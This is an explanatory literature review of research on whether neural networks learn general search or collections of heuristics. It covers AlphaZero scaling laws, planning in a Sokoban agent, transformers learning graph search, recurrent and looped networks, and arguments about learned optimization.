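*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) trained networks of many sizes to play Connect Four and Pentago, using the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces, and they rotate a quarter of the board after each move. As in Leela, the network guides an external tree search. The networks all had the same number of layers and differed only in width, from 4 to 256 neurons per layer.

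In both games, a network's expected score against another depended on the ratio of their sizes:

E = 1 / (1 + (N₂ / N₁)^α)

E is the first network's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, and N₁ and N₂ are the two networks' parameter counts. The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent should therefore score about 65%, and one with ten times as many about 88%. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, each doubling of the parameter count adds about 106 points. The trend flattened only when the networks came close to perfect play.

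Longer training strengthened the effect of size, though with diminishing returns. Larger networks also played better than smaller ones trained on the same number of positions.

### Why stronger play need not mean deeper look-ahead

These results come from networks combined with an external search. The follow-up study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), gave every network the same 300 search steps per move. A network that evaluates moves more accurately directs those steps towards better moves, so it can win more games without looking ahead itself. The wider networks also had no extra layers, so they had no extra sequential steps in which to follow a line of play.

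More accurate stored evaluations of positions could produce the same smooth curves. Suppose neither of two networks looks ahead, but one has learned that a common opening position is nearly winning and the other rates it as even. The first will win more often. Larger networks have room to learn accurate values for more positions, so strength rises steadily with size.

The 2024 study found some evidence for this. A few positions come up in many games, but most are rare. Neumann and Gros ranked positions by how often they came up and found that frequency fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. The hundredth most common position therefore came up about a fortieth to a hundredth as often as the most common one. They then compared the networks' estimates for Connect Four positions with the true values, computed by a program that solves the game. Larger networks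 were more accurate, and all the networks tended to be most accurate on the most common positions.

Those common positions are mostly openings, which are the hardest to solve by search because so many continuations follow from them. The solver needed much less time for the rarer, later positions. If the networks had calculated ahead, they should have done best on these later positions, where the least was left to calculate. They did better on the common early positions instead, which suggests that they had learned values for familiar positions.

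This explanation is incomplete. Neumann and Gros had reported in 2022 that error on solver-labelled positions poorly predicted how strength grows with size. The networks were also small, with only three hidden layers, so we can infer little from them about look-ahead in a much deeper network like Leela's. Neither study examined whether the networks represent future moves.

Jenner and colleagues used a smaller network in their Leela research, but only to filter out easy puzzles. The smaller network's failures on the harder puzzles show that it is weaker, but they don't show that it looks fewer moves ahead. It may have looked ahead in the easy puzzles, or found the right move in the harder ones and then overridden it, as Leela sometimes does.

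### Larger agents that became weaker

Strength doesn't always rise with size. In 2024, Neumann and Gros also trained agents on checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from rows of pits. In both games, strength rose with size up to a point and then fell. At least in Oware, the agents hadn't reached perfect play, since agents trained with different settings became stronger.

Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to how these games end. Checkers and Oware empty the board as play goes on, so many games pass through the same few endings. Late positions are far more varied in Connect Four and Pentago, which fill the board, so each one is rare. In Oware, none of the most common positions were late ones, but more than 80% of the positions ranked just below them were.

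Smaller Oware networks estimated openings well but endings badly, with errors up to ten times larger once late positions began to dominate the ranking. Larger networks were more accurate on endings but less accurate on openings. The improvement in endings doesn't make up for the loss in openings, because the external search relies on the network most in the opening and can solve a nearly empty board by brute force.

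The largest Oware network's error on early positions fell at first, levelled off and then rose towards the end of training, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest this happens because the value of an opening depends on how well both sides play afterwards, so the right answer keeps changing during training. The value of a late position hardly changes, so a network fitting many of these stable values may lose what it learned about openings.

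The mechanism is still a hypothesis. Removing all late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem, and the analysis left out most positions because they appeared only once. The pattern was also harder to see in checkers. But the decline does show that a larger network trained in the same way can get worse at the decisions whose consequences last longest.

Neumann and Gros also cite chess experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, in which networks solved puzzles better after training on positions sampled uniformly than on positions sampled in proportion to how often people reach them. So the mix of training positions can matter as well as the number of parameters.

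### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

Sokoban allows a more direct test, because researchers have worked out in some detail how one network plans its moves. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

Most of this research uses an agent called DRC(3,3), which has about 1.3 million parameters. Each of its three layers has a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid. One of these numbers, taken across the whole grid, is called a channel. The agent runs the layers three times before each move and keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue a plan it has already started. It learned through reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for each step. It has no external search and no built-in model of what its moves do.

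Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the agent stores its plan in what they call path channels. For example, if a "push right" channel is active on a square, the agent intends to push a box right from that square. Kernels, which are small grids of weights, set how the value on one square affects the values on nearby squares. They build the plan as follows:

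1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and activate path channels next to them.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these fragments, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels that continue straight on are stronger than those that turn, so routes turn mainly when they have to.
3. Obstacles add negative values. The extension kernels spread these back along a blocked route, which erases it and lets another route form.
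4. When several directions are active on the same square, each one weakens the others until only the strongest remains.

Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 6. The full plan needs "push right" to be active in columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the agent starts with columns 2 and 5, it can complete the plan by extending both ends by one square at the same time. Working forwards from the box alone would take three extensions.

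Some path channels store moves that the agent will make much later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the agent can keep the second push in a long-term channel until it has made the first.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the agent depends on these channels by erasing what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing this memory in all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. They also found the extension kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks trained from different random starts.

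Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the term requires. The agent generates alternative routes, drops blocked ones and chooses between the rest, and Taufeeque and colleagues regard the channel values as a kind of internal value function. But those values don't represent a route's length. The agent tends to take shorter routes because they connect box and target sooner, so its choice depends more on which route connects first than on a comparison of scores. An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), looked for separate values for competing plans and found none. It concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search explicitly.

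The method also works on some levels larger than those used in training. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the agent's output stage, which only accepts grids of 10 by 10 squares, with one that works at any size. The agent then solved long zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but none larger, no matter how much time it had. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. This suggests that the agent already has the right procedure for large grids, but that its signals fade before they reach the other end. But the procedure isn't fully general, because in one small level the agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target.

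### What happens when researchers change the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the agent's plan controls its actions. They trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and used probes to find the patterns that represent each planned direction on a square. They then built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route.

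The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with patterns from untrained probes.

| Layer changed | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, untrained probe | Long push, trained probe | Long push, untrained probe |
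|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These effects are large, but the levels were simple and made for the purpose. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) changed the direction of a box in 49.3% of attempts. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a success in any direction that didn't immediately trap the box. Changing the agent's own planned steps worked in only 7.1% of attempts, partly because those plans matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The plan for the boxes therefore strongly influences behaviour, while the plan for the agent's steps seems to fill in the moves between pushes.

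Bush and colleagues also measured how far ahead the agent plans. In one set of levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. The agent can avoid this mistake only if its plan reaches back from the end of the corridor to the entrance. The researchers made it stand still for a number of "thinking steps" while its layers kept running. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no thinking steps for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. So how far ahead it plans depends partly on how long it runs before it acts, even when its parameters stay the same.

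### Plans in networks of different sizes

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained three Sokoban networks for two billion steps each, with the same settings, and compared the plans inside them. DRC(1,1) has one layer and runs it once per move. The third network, a ResNet, has no memory and computes its plan from scratch for every move. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe predicts the planned box movements. A score of 100% means the probe found every planned movement and made no false predictions.

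| | DRC(1,1) | DRC(3,3) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.99 million | 1.29 million | 3.07 million |
| Computation per move | One layer, once | Three layers, three times | One pass through nine blocks |
| Medium levels solved | Fewer than the ResNet | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| F1 score of the plan probe | 60% or 72% | 84% to 86% | 84.5% |
| Box moves predicted 50 steps ahead | Fewer than in DRC(3,3) | At least 90% | 80% |

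The study gives two figures for DRC(1,1), both well below those for DRC(3,3). The probe predicted DRC(1,1)'s next few box moves well but its later ones less well. Thinking steps helped both agents, but only DRC(3,3) solved levels with longer solutions as the number of steps increased.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size on look-ahead. DRC(3,3) has only 30% more parameters than DRC(1,1), but it runs nine layers in sequence for each move instead of one. The ResNet has by far the most parameters, yet its plans reach no further than DRC(3,3)'s and it solves fewer levels. Computation per move and memory seem to matter more here than the number of parameters. DRC(1,1) also trained unstably and didn't match the learning curve its designers reported, so poor training may explain part of its weakness.

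Bush and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison with two other agents, one with a single layer that runs nine times per move and one with nine separate layers that each run once. Both apply nine layers in sequence and trained for 100 million steps, but the nine-layer agent has more layers to store what it learns. It solved 94.2% of new levels, compared with 84.9% for the single-layer agent. Given five thinking steps, the nine-layer agent solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels, and the single-layer agent an additional 0.8%.

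The agent with more layers was stronger and gained more from extra time, but it took more moves to arrive at a plan than the agent that ran one layer repeatedly. This hints that extra parameters can improve play without making a network plan faster, though the comparison included only one agent of each kind.

How far ahead a network plans also depends on the game. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on a small version of Pac-Man. They found little sign that it planned the rest of the game, but they could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. Ghosts chase the player, so a long plan would soon be out of date.

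### Does longer training produce longer plans?

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their Sokoban agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes to read the agent's plan and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. The probes' accuracy and the number of extra levels solved rose together. The agent began to improve its plan during the thinking steps at about the same stage of training.

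This fits the idea that the agent benefits from extra time because it uses that time to plan, but it is weaker evidence that its plans got longer. The probe scores average over all squares, so they don't separate near moves from distant ones. An agent that plays more consistently is also easier to predict, which would raise the scores even if it looked no further ahead. A corridor test on each saved copy would more directly measure how far ahead the agent plans.

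In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues followed training for much longer. They measured the benefit of thinking as the share of levels solved with eight thinking steps minus the share solved with none. Most of this benefit appeared by 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until 200 million. After that, it stayed level on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The agent's performance without thinking steps kept improving, from 47.9% of medium levels solved after 100 million training steps to 66.6% after 500 million and 76.6% after two billion.

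The researchers speculate that the agent developed better heuristics for when to think on medium puzzles. They have good evidence that it gives itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, usually in the first few moves, although every step reduces its reward. Its plans are worse than usual when a loop begins and improve faster during the loop. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. An agent that has learned to pause when it needs to would gain less from an imposed pause. On this account, the heuristics help the agent get enough time to plan and haven't replaced planning.

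But the study doesn't show that these heuristics improved after 200 million steps, and the benefit of thinking steps may have declined simply because the agent had fewer failures left to correct. The share of medium levels that it failed without thinking steps fell from 52.1% after 100 million steps to 23.4% after two billion. If thinking steps always corrected a tenth of the failures, their benefit would drop from 5.2 to 2.3 percentage points without any change in how the agent plans. On hard levels, where the agent still had more failures to correct, the benefit held steady. The agent may also have learned to complete its plans in fewer steps, which would make thinking steps less useful.

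Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of the DRC(3,3) from this long training run in their 2025 experiment. After two billion training steps, ten times as many as the benefit of thinking had taken to peak, the agent's success still depended heavily on its stored plan. Any heuristics it had gained by then had not made the plan unnecessary.

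## When does extra size fail to produce search, or strengthen shortcuts?

The Sokoban agent learned to plan with only 1.3 million parameters, but that doesn't show whether extra parameters make a network more likely to learn to search. The most direct tests of this use graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, which in these experiments usually run one way. Many reasoning problems have this form. For example, "If Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded" is a link, and proving that Alice can shiver means finding a path of such links to that conclusion.

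### A transformer that learned to search

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a list of a graph's links in random order, along with a start vertex and a goal vertex. The network had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong path, whichever is shorter. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong path ends after two, the lookahead is two, because two steps of search are enough to rule out the wrong paths.

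In random graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer. The researchers therefore also built a "balanced" set of graphs, in which every lookahead was equally common and simple cues didn't reveal the answer. They generated new examples throughout training, so the networks could not succeed by memorizing.

A six-layer network trained on 883 million examples from ordinary random graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of five, although some of its training examples had that lookahead. Training a network of the same size on the same number of balanced examples instead made it nearly perfect on every kind of graph the researchers tested.

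To find out how the successful network worked, Saparov and colleagues altered its attention and its inputs on 2,000 examples and traced the effects. They found that the network works on all vertices in parallel. For each vertex, it stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If the set for vertex 1 contains 3 and the set for 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. The distance covered can double with every layer, from one step to two, four and eight. This procedure explained almost all the examples in the trained networks and none of the behaviour of an untrained one.

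The procedure is more general than a bag of heuristics, but a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle only 13 and 14 beyond that range. Its layers also often merged smaller sets than they could have, probably because the network had more layers than its training examples required and so gained nothing from covering the greatest possible distance.

### Larger networks were no better at finding the method

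Saparov and colleagues then tested two kinds of scaling. In one, they kept the network at eight layers and increased the maximum number of vertices in the graphs, training 14 networks from different random starts at each graph size. The share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew.

Next, they fixed the maximum at 31 vertices and varied the network's width. Larger networks reached a poor solution sooner, but how much more training they needed to reach the correct one followed no pattern. Some networks did reach it, so the obstacle was training difficulty, not a lack of capacity. But they used only four random starts per size, and results varied greatly between starts, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of size.

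Writing out the steps helped only partly. The researchers trained networks to carry out depth-first search, which follows one path to its end, then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. Larger networks needed fewer examples, though they used more computation in total.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that transformers can, in principle, search graphs. Two layers are enough for efficient depth-first search, and extra layers extend look-ahead exponentially. The paper also proves that training can find the two-layer method, but only for a specially designed sequence of examples and with the first layer fixed in advance.

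Much larger models with written reasoning can search further, but those tested in 2025 also failed abruptly as the required lookahead grew. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on an existing graph benchmark. They scored 99% and 96%, but the benchmark's average lookahead was below two. On new graphs with lookaheads of up to 800, accuracy collapsed at around 100 to 200 steps, and at shorter lookaheads when the start had many branches. OpenAI's larger o3 found 10% of the paths at lookaheads of 300 and 512 when there were two branches, and none when there were more.

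The models rarely ran out of space to write. In 15 of the 20 failures in which R1 reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a link listed in the prompt. The models also failed on long chains without branches, but were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in order. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right link in a long list rather than in choosing between paths. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the study can't show where current models would fail.

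### Training data that rewards a shortcut

Adding harder examples can make a network less likely to learn a general method. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to predict which vertices are connected in a 20-vertex graph with two-way links. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but scored nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices. They had learned the shortcut of predicting that two vertices are connected if both have many links.

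Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can trace connections across at most 3^L links. Two layers can therefore cover nine links, just enough for a chain of ten vertices. Training pairs within this distance push the network towards tracing the links, while pairs beyond it push the network towards the shortcut, because counting links still gives a good guess when the path is too long to trace. When the researchers removed graphs with longer distances from the training data, standard transformers learned the exact method.

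This theory explains the failure at two layers but not in deeper networks. Three layers could trace 27 links, and no two vertices in a 20-vertex graph are more than 19 links apart, so with a third layer, training should no longer have favored the shortcut. But Ye and colleagues report that adding layers to the standard transformers did not help. Deeper networks must keep the shortcut for some other reason, such as having learned it first.

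The form of the training signal also matters. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) used the same kind of graph as Xu and colleagues, with several paths leading out from a central point, but required the model to write out the whole path to the target. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later vertex follows from the one before it. Models that write one token at a time did no better than guessing which path to take, because they learned to follow links, and this shortcut used up the training signal they needed to learn the first step. Frydenlund found several ways to change the supervision so that the same kind of model solved the task.

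Size does help when a graph's structure allows an easier exact method. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on single pairs of vertices labelled "connected" or "not connected", so the networks had to store the graph in their parameters. Some graphs were grids whose links lead only up or to the right. Such a grid has a path from (1, 2) to (3, 5) because neither coordinate decreases. A network that learns the coordinates can answer by comparing them, without tracing a path.

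Wider networks generalized better on grids. On graphs made of many separate chains, which lack a grid's simple coordinates, extra width brought no comparable gain. Adding vertices while keeping the number of chains fixed helped more, but it also gave the networks more vertex pairs to learn from. Whether larger models learn connectivity better therefore depends on the kind of graph, even when the task is the same.

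### Enough capacity to memorize

A network can also be too large for the rules in its data. In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Washington is the capital of the USA". They replaced all names with random codes, then tested the models on missing facts that followed from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, A is C's grandfather. The model had to choose the answer from ten options in a forward pass.

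As models trained on a real graph with 310,116 facts grew, their error on the training facts fell steadily, but their error on the missing facts fell and then rose. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to excess memorization, since a model that can store every fact can rely less on the rules that connect them. This resembles the dip that Huang and colleagues found in modular addition when they widened networks but kept the training set small.

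The researchers used artificial graphs to separate the effects of data and training time. With more facts from the same underlying graph, the model size that performed best was larger, and the best performance was higher. Longer training lowered the best size until about 4,000 steps, after which it stayed the same. The number of rules hardly affected the best size.

What did predict the best size was a measure the researchers call graph search entropy, the amount of information a random walk through the graph can reveal:

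H = N × (log λ + R)

N is the number of entities, λ measures how quickly the number of possible routes grows with each step, and R is the average uncertainty about which type of relation comes next. The best model size grew by about 124 parameters for each extra bit, and the fit explained 85% of the variation. The fit's prediction was also close to the best size for the real graph.

The paper's 2026 revision is more cautious about whether extra size does harm. It describes the best size as the smallest sufficient one, and reports that, with enough training, smaller models can reach the same minimum error as larger ones. This is good evidence that extra parameters are unnecessary beyond some point, but weaker evidence that they damage reasoning. The researchers repeated each fact many times, about 30 for the real graph. They didn't examine the models' activations, so the memorization account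 rests mainly on the gap between training and test error.

Sagawa and colleagues reported a related effect in image classifiers in 2020. In one task, networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared in front of water. Enlarging the networks well beyond the size needed to fit every training picture improved average accuracy but could lower accuracy on birds with the unusual background. A large network can use the background for most pictures and memorize only the few exceptions. Giving the exceptions more weight in training didn't solve the problem in large networks. Discarding some of the typical pictures worked much better, so the harm came from the combination of size and unbalanced data.

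### Repeating layers instead of adding parameters

Extra width doesn't give a network more steps to follow a path. Recurrent networks, such as the Sokoban agent, gain steps by reusing their layers. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on 9-by-9 mazes and tested them on 13-by-13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes. With five more repetitions at test time, they solved over 70% without further training.

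The researchers also trained ordinary networks that differed only in having separate parameters for each layer. These had more parameters but did worse on larger mazes. At 44 layers, for example, they solved 22.5%, while the recurrent networks solved 29.7%. Reusing layers favours parameters that make progress at every repetition, and such parameters are more likely to work on longer problems.

But running longer doesn't always help. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one attention block, repeated three times, to find connected vertices in paths of four. With six repetitions, the same block was perfect on paths of 16. It missed connections with fewer repetitions and reported false ones with more.

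The mathematics shows why. Each repetition triples the distance over which the block carries information, but it can also weaken the signal that separates connected vertices from unconnected ones. After t repetitions, the block has multiplied this signal by

γ^((3^t − 1)/2)

where training sets γ. A perfect rule would have γ = 1. If three repetitions aren't enough to finish the training examples, training settles on a value slightly below 1, which reduces the error at that depth. Suppose γ is 0.99. The signal keeps 88% of its strength after three repetitions, 2.6% after six and 0.002% after seven. An error too small to matter in training therefore sets a limit on how far the method extends.

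*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of methods at a fixed size. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer transformer to decide which of two vertices can be reached from a starting vertex. They trained on distances of three to six links and tested on seven to twelve. One version answered directly, one wrote out its steps, and one received blank "pause" tokens before answering. The other two were recurrent, feeding their final activations back in as input for six rounds.

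Most versions did well at the training distances, but only the recurrent ones stayed highly accurate at longer distances, where the version that wrote out its steps did worst. Cheng and Zhang had tried to remove superficial cues from the graphs, but correct answers still tended to have fewer incoming links. When they reversed this cue without changing the right answer, accuracy dropped sharply in the direct and pause versions. The written-steps version relied on a similar cue to choose its first step. The recurrent versions were much less sensitive to both cues.

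To test whether one of the recurrent versions searched outwards from the start, the researchers swapped two links in the graph to make the other answer correct. They then copied the activations from one round on the altered graph into the run on the original. Swaps near the start of the path affected the answer from early rounds, while swaps further along affected it only in later rounds. Eight of the network's 20 components were enough to reproduce about 91% of its choices on new problems. So the network used a general method to determine its output, and it learned this method without extra parameters or examples of the steps.

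Similar results hold for facts stored in a network's parameters, where a standard transformer learned to chain facts only after grokking. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that more repetitions during training let a network learn longer chains without more parameters. After a network mastered chains of up to 20 facts, 50 more training steps could be enough to exceed 90% accuracy on chains of 21. The gains from extra repetitions were uneven, since networks with seven and eight repetitions both reached chains of 16 facts.

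Recurrence doesn't guarantee success either. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), networks trained on paths of one to five links were tested on longer ones. An ordinary transformer scored 77% at six links and fell to chance at eight. The paper's recurrent network solved eight-link paths, but another recurrent design, the Universal Transformer, also scored at chance on them.

Small recursive networks drew wide attention in 2025 for their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on the first version. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) then reached 45% on that version and 8% on the harder second version, using a two-layer network of 7 million parameters. Most large language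 models at the time scored lower, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network repeatedly revises a stored answer, for up to 16 rounds (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Critics have questioned which parts of these systems produce the gains. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses suggesting that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model owed its results mostly to repetition rather than to its hierarchy. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points to another source, a procedure that runs the smaller network on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes a majority vote, so a high score can't be credited to recursion alone. The puzzle scores also don't show whether the network searches. Testing that would require an intervention like Cheng and Zhang's.

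### Problems on which larger models do worse

Neumann and Gros found that larger AlphaZero agents could be weaker than smaller ones at some games. Two studies from 2026 report declines as language models get larger, but neither shows that the larger models had switched to a shortcut.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 standard problems. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. The larger models also wrote longer answers to these problems, averaging 202 tokens compared with 127 for the smaller models.

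Hakim then asked seven models to answer the 115 problems briefly. Accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points in the larger models and fell by 3.1 in the smaller ones, which cut the smaller models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. On the problems from two of the five benchmarks, which cover school mathematics and science, the larger models moved ahead. They could solve many of these problems but got them wrong when they gave longer answers. Brief answers didn't narrow the smaller models' lead on reading comprehension.

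The size of this effect is uncertain because Hakim selected problems on which larger models had done badly under the usual prompt. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so almost any new prompt would have fixed a few. Selecting problems with one group of models and testing brevity on another would avoid this bias.

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for similar reversals in 19 models that answer questions about images. They compared smaller and larger models from the same family on narrow types of question. The smaller model did clearly better in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). In one test of fitting together pieces of a picture, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%.

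Total parameter counts can also mislead. The larger model in that example is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, fewer than the smaller model. Such models don't explain all the reversals, since 193 of the 375 were between models that use all their parameters. But only about a third of the 375 had a raw p-value below 0.05, and 87% of the affected performance curves went up and down instead of falling steadily with size. Thirteen types of question showed reversals in at least three of the four families, so chance is unlikely to explain every reversal, though differences in training data or in how the models process images still could.

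### Exact rules without an exact method

Even in a game with simple rules, a network can learn many local rules instead of one general method. In Othello, a move flips every line of opposing pieces trapped between the new piece and another of the same colour. A transformer trained only on lists of moves learned to predict legal moves, and probes could read the state of the board from its activations. In 2024, researchers examined how it kept track of the board and found many neurons with local rules, rather than one flipping procedure applied everywhere. For example, one rule updates certain squares when a particular move has just occurred and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

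The network therefore had an accurate model of the board, but built it from a collection of heuristics rather than a single procedure, even though data was plentiful and the rule was exact. The architecture may be one reason, since a transformer with separate parameters in each layer has no simple way to reuse one flipping rule for lines of every length. The study examined only one network, so it can't show whether a larger one would work differently.

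Go provides stronger evidence that a very capable system can lack a general method. KataGo, an open Go program that combines a neural network with an external search, plays far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent to exploit it, and a later version of this opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat this opponent. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo failed to recognize that the ring was in danger until it was too late. A strong amateur later learned the strategy and won with it without a computer's help during the games.

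KataGo's network can misjudge a group of stones because the group forms a ring. A general procedure for checking whether a group can survive would not fail for that reason, so the network must judge groups some other way, one that works on the shapes that normally arise in self-play.

In 2024, researchers tested three defences for KataGo: training it on hand-made positions containing such rings, training it over several rounds against new attackers, and replacing its usual type of network with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. None of these experiments varied only the number of parameters, so the effect of size alone remains untested.

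## Do these trends support expecting one general search process in frontier models?

Most of the networks that researchers have opened up are small, narrow or several years old. Any claim that a frontier model contains a single search process is therefore an extrapolation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A network that faces very varied tasks can't afford a separate narrow rule for every situation.
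2. Training favours compact solutions, and a procedure for working out answers is more compact than a long list of rules.
3. The most compact solution to many tasks at once is one search process that takes a different goal each time.
4. More parameters, data and training strengthen each of these steps.

The first two steps come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. John Wentworth added the third in 2022. Neither text includes the fourth step in this form. Hubinger and colleagues expect a larger model to be able to implement more algorithms, including ones that search, but only if training already rewards search. They also point out that a tight limit on model size favours compact methods, because training has to get the most performance out of each parameter. That pressure is weaker in a larger network.

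### Search as a compact rule

A maze illustrates the second step. Directions through one long maze take up more space than a short program that solves any maze. Even training on a single maze could therefore produce the general solver, if training favours short descriptions strongly enough.

Wentworth argues that search is especially worth reusing because each search contains smaller ones. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a network that can give its search process a new goal needs to store the process only once. The search would still use heuristics, because efficient search depends on them. Heuristics tend to be specific to one kind of problem, but Wentworth argues that a general method can generate them by ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using that solution as a guide. In a maze,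 for example, ignoring the walls leaves the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests which passage to try first.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the trade-off between rules and search with a small model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. Training has P bits to spend. It can use f(x) of them to build a network that does x bits of search on every problem it meets, and divide the rest among N situations that each need their own rules. The best choice of x maximizes

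(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that f(x) = x²:

| Training budget P | Situations N | Bits from rules, per situation | Bits from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 975 | 50 |

In the first three rows, search takes over from rules as the number of situations grows, which illustrates the argument. In the last row, ten times as much training on the same 100 situations improves the rules but leaves the amount of search unchanged. So in this example, scale favours search only if the variety of situations grows too. It probably does for frontier models, since their developers keep adding new kinds of data. But the formula also assumes that no rule helps in two situations, and real heuristics often do. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, uses its rule for "6 plus 9" to predict the year in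 a journal citation. Each such overlap makes rules more efficient than the formula suggests.

### Why training might not choose search

Ivan Vendrov argued in 2022 that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. A program that searches may be short, but it takes a lot of computation to run, and gradient descent doesn't select for short programs. It adjusts a computation of fixed size, with the same number of layers and the same memory whether or not the result searches, so computation used to evaluate bad candidates can't be used for a better set of rules.

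In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov also pointed out that weight decay favours small parameters, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had some mathematics suggesting that the two might be nearly equivalent.

Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, since they expect a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out in advance, during training. They also thought that many 2019 models, which used far more computation in training than in use, were probably just networks of "highly-tuned heuristics".

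*Searching for Search* describes a further problem, which comes from the design of transformers. Information moves only upwards through the layers, and each layer has its own parameters. If a search has to evaluate positions at three stages, the network must learn the evaluation three times. A search procedure that needs many copies of its own parts is no longer compact, so the second step of the argument is much weaker.

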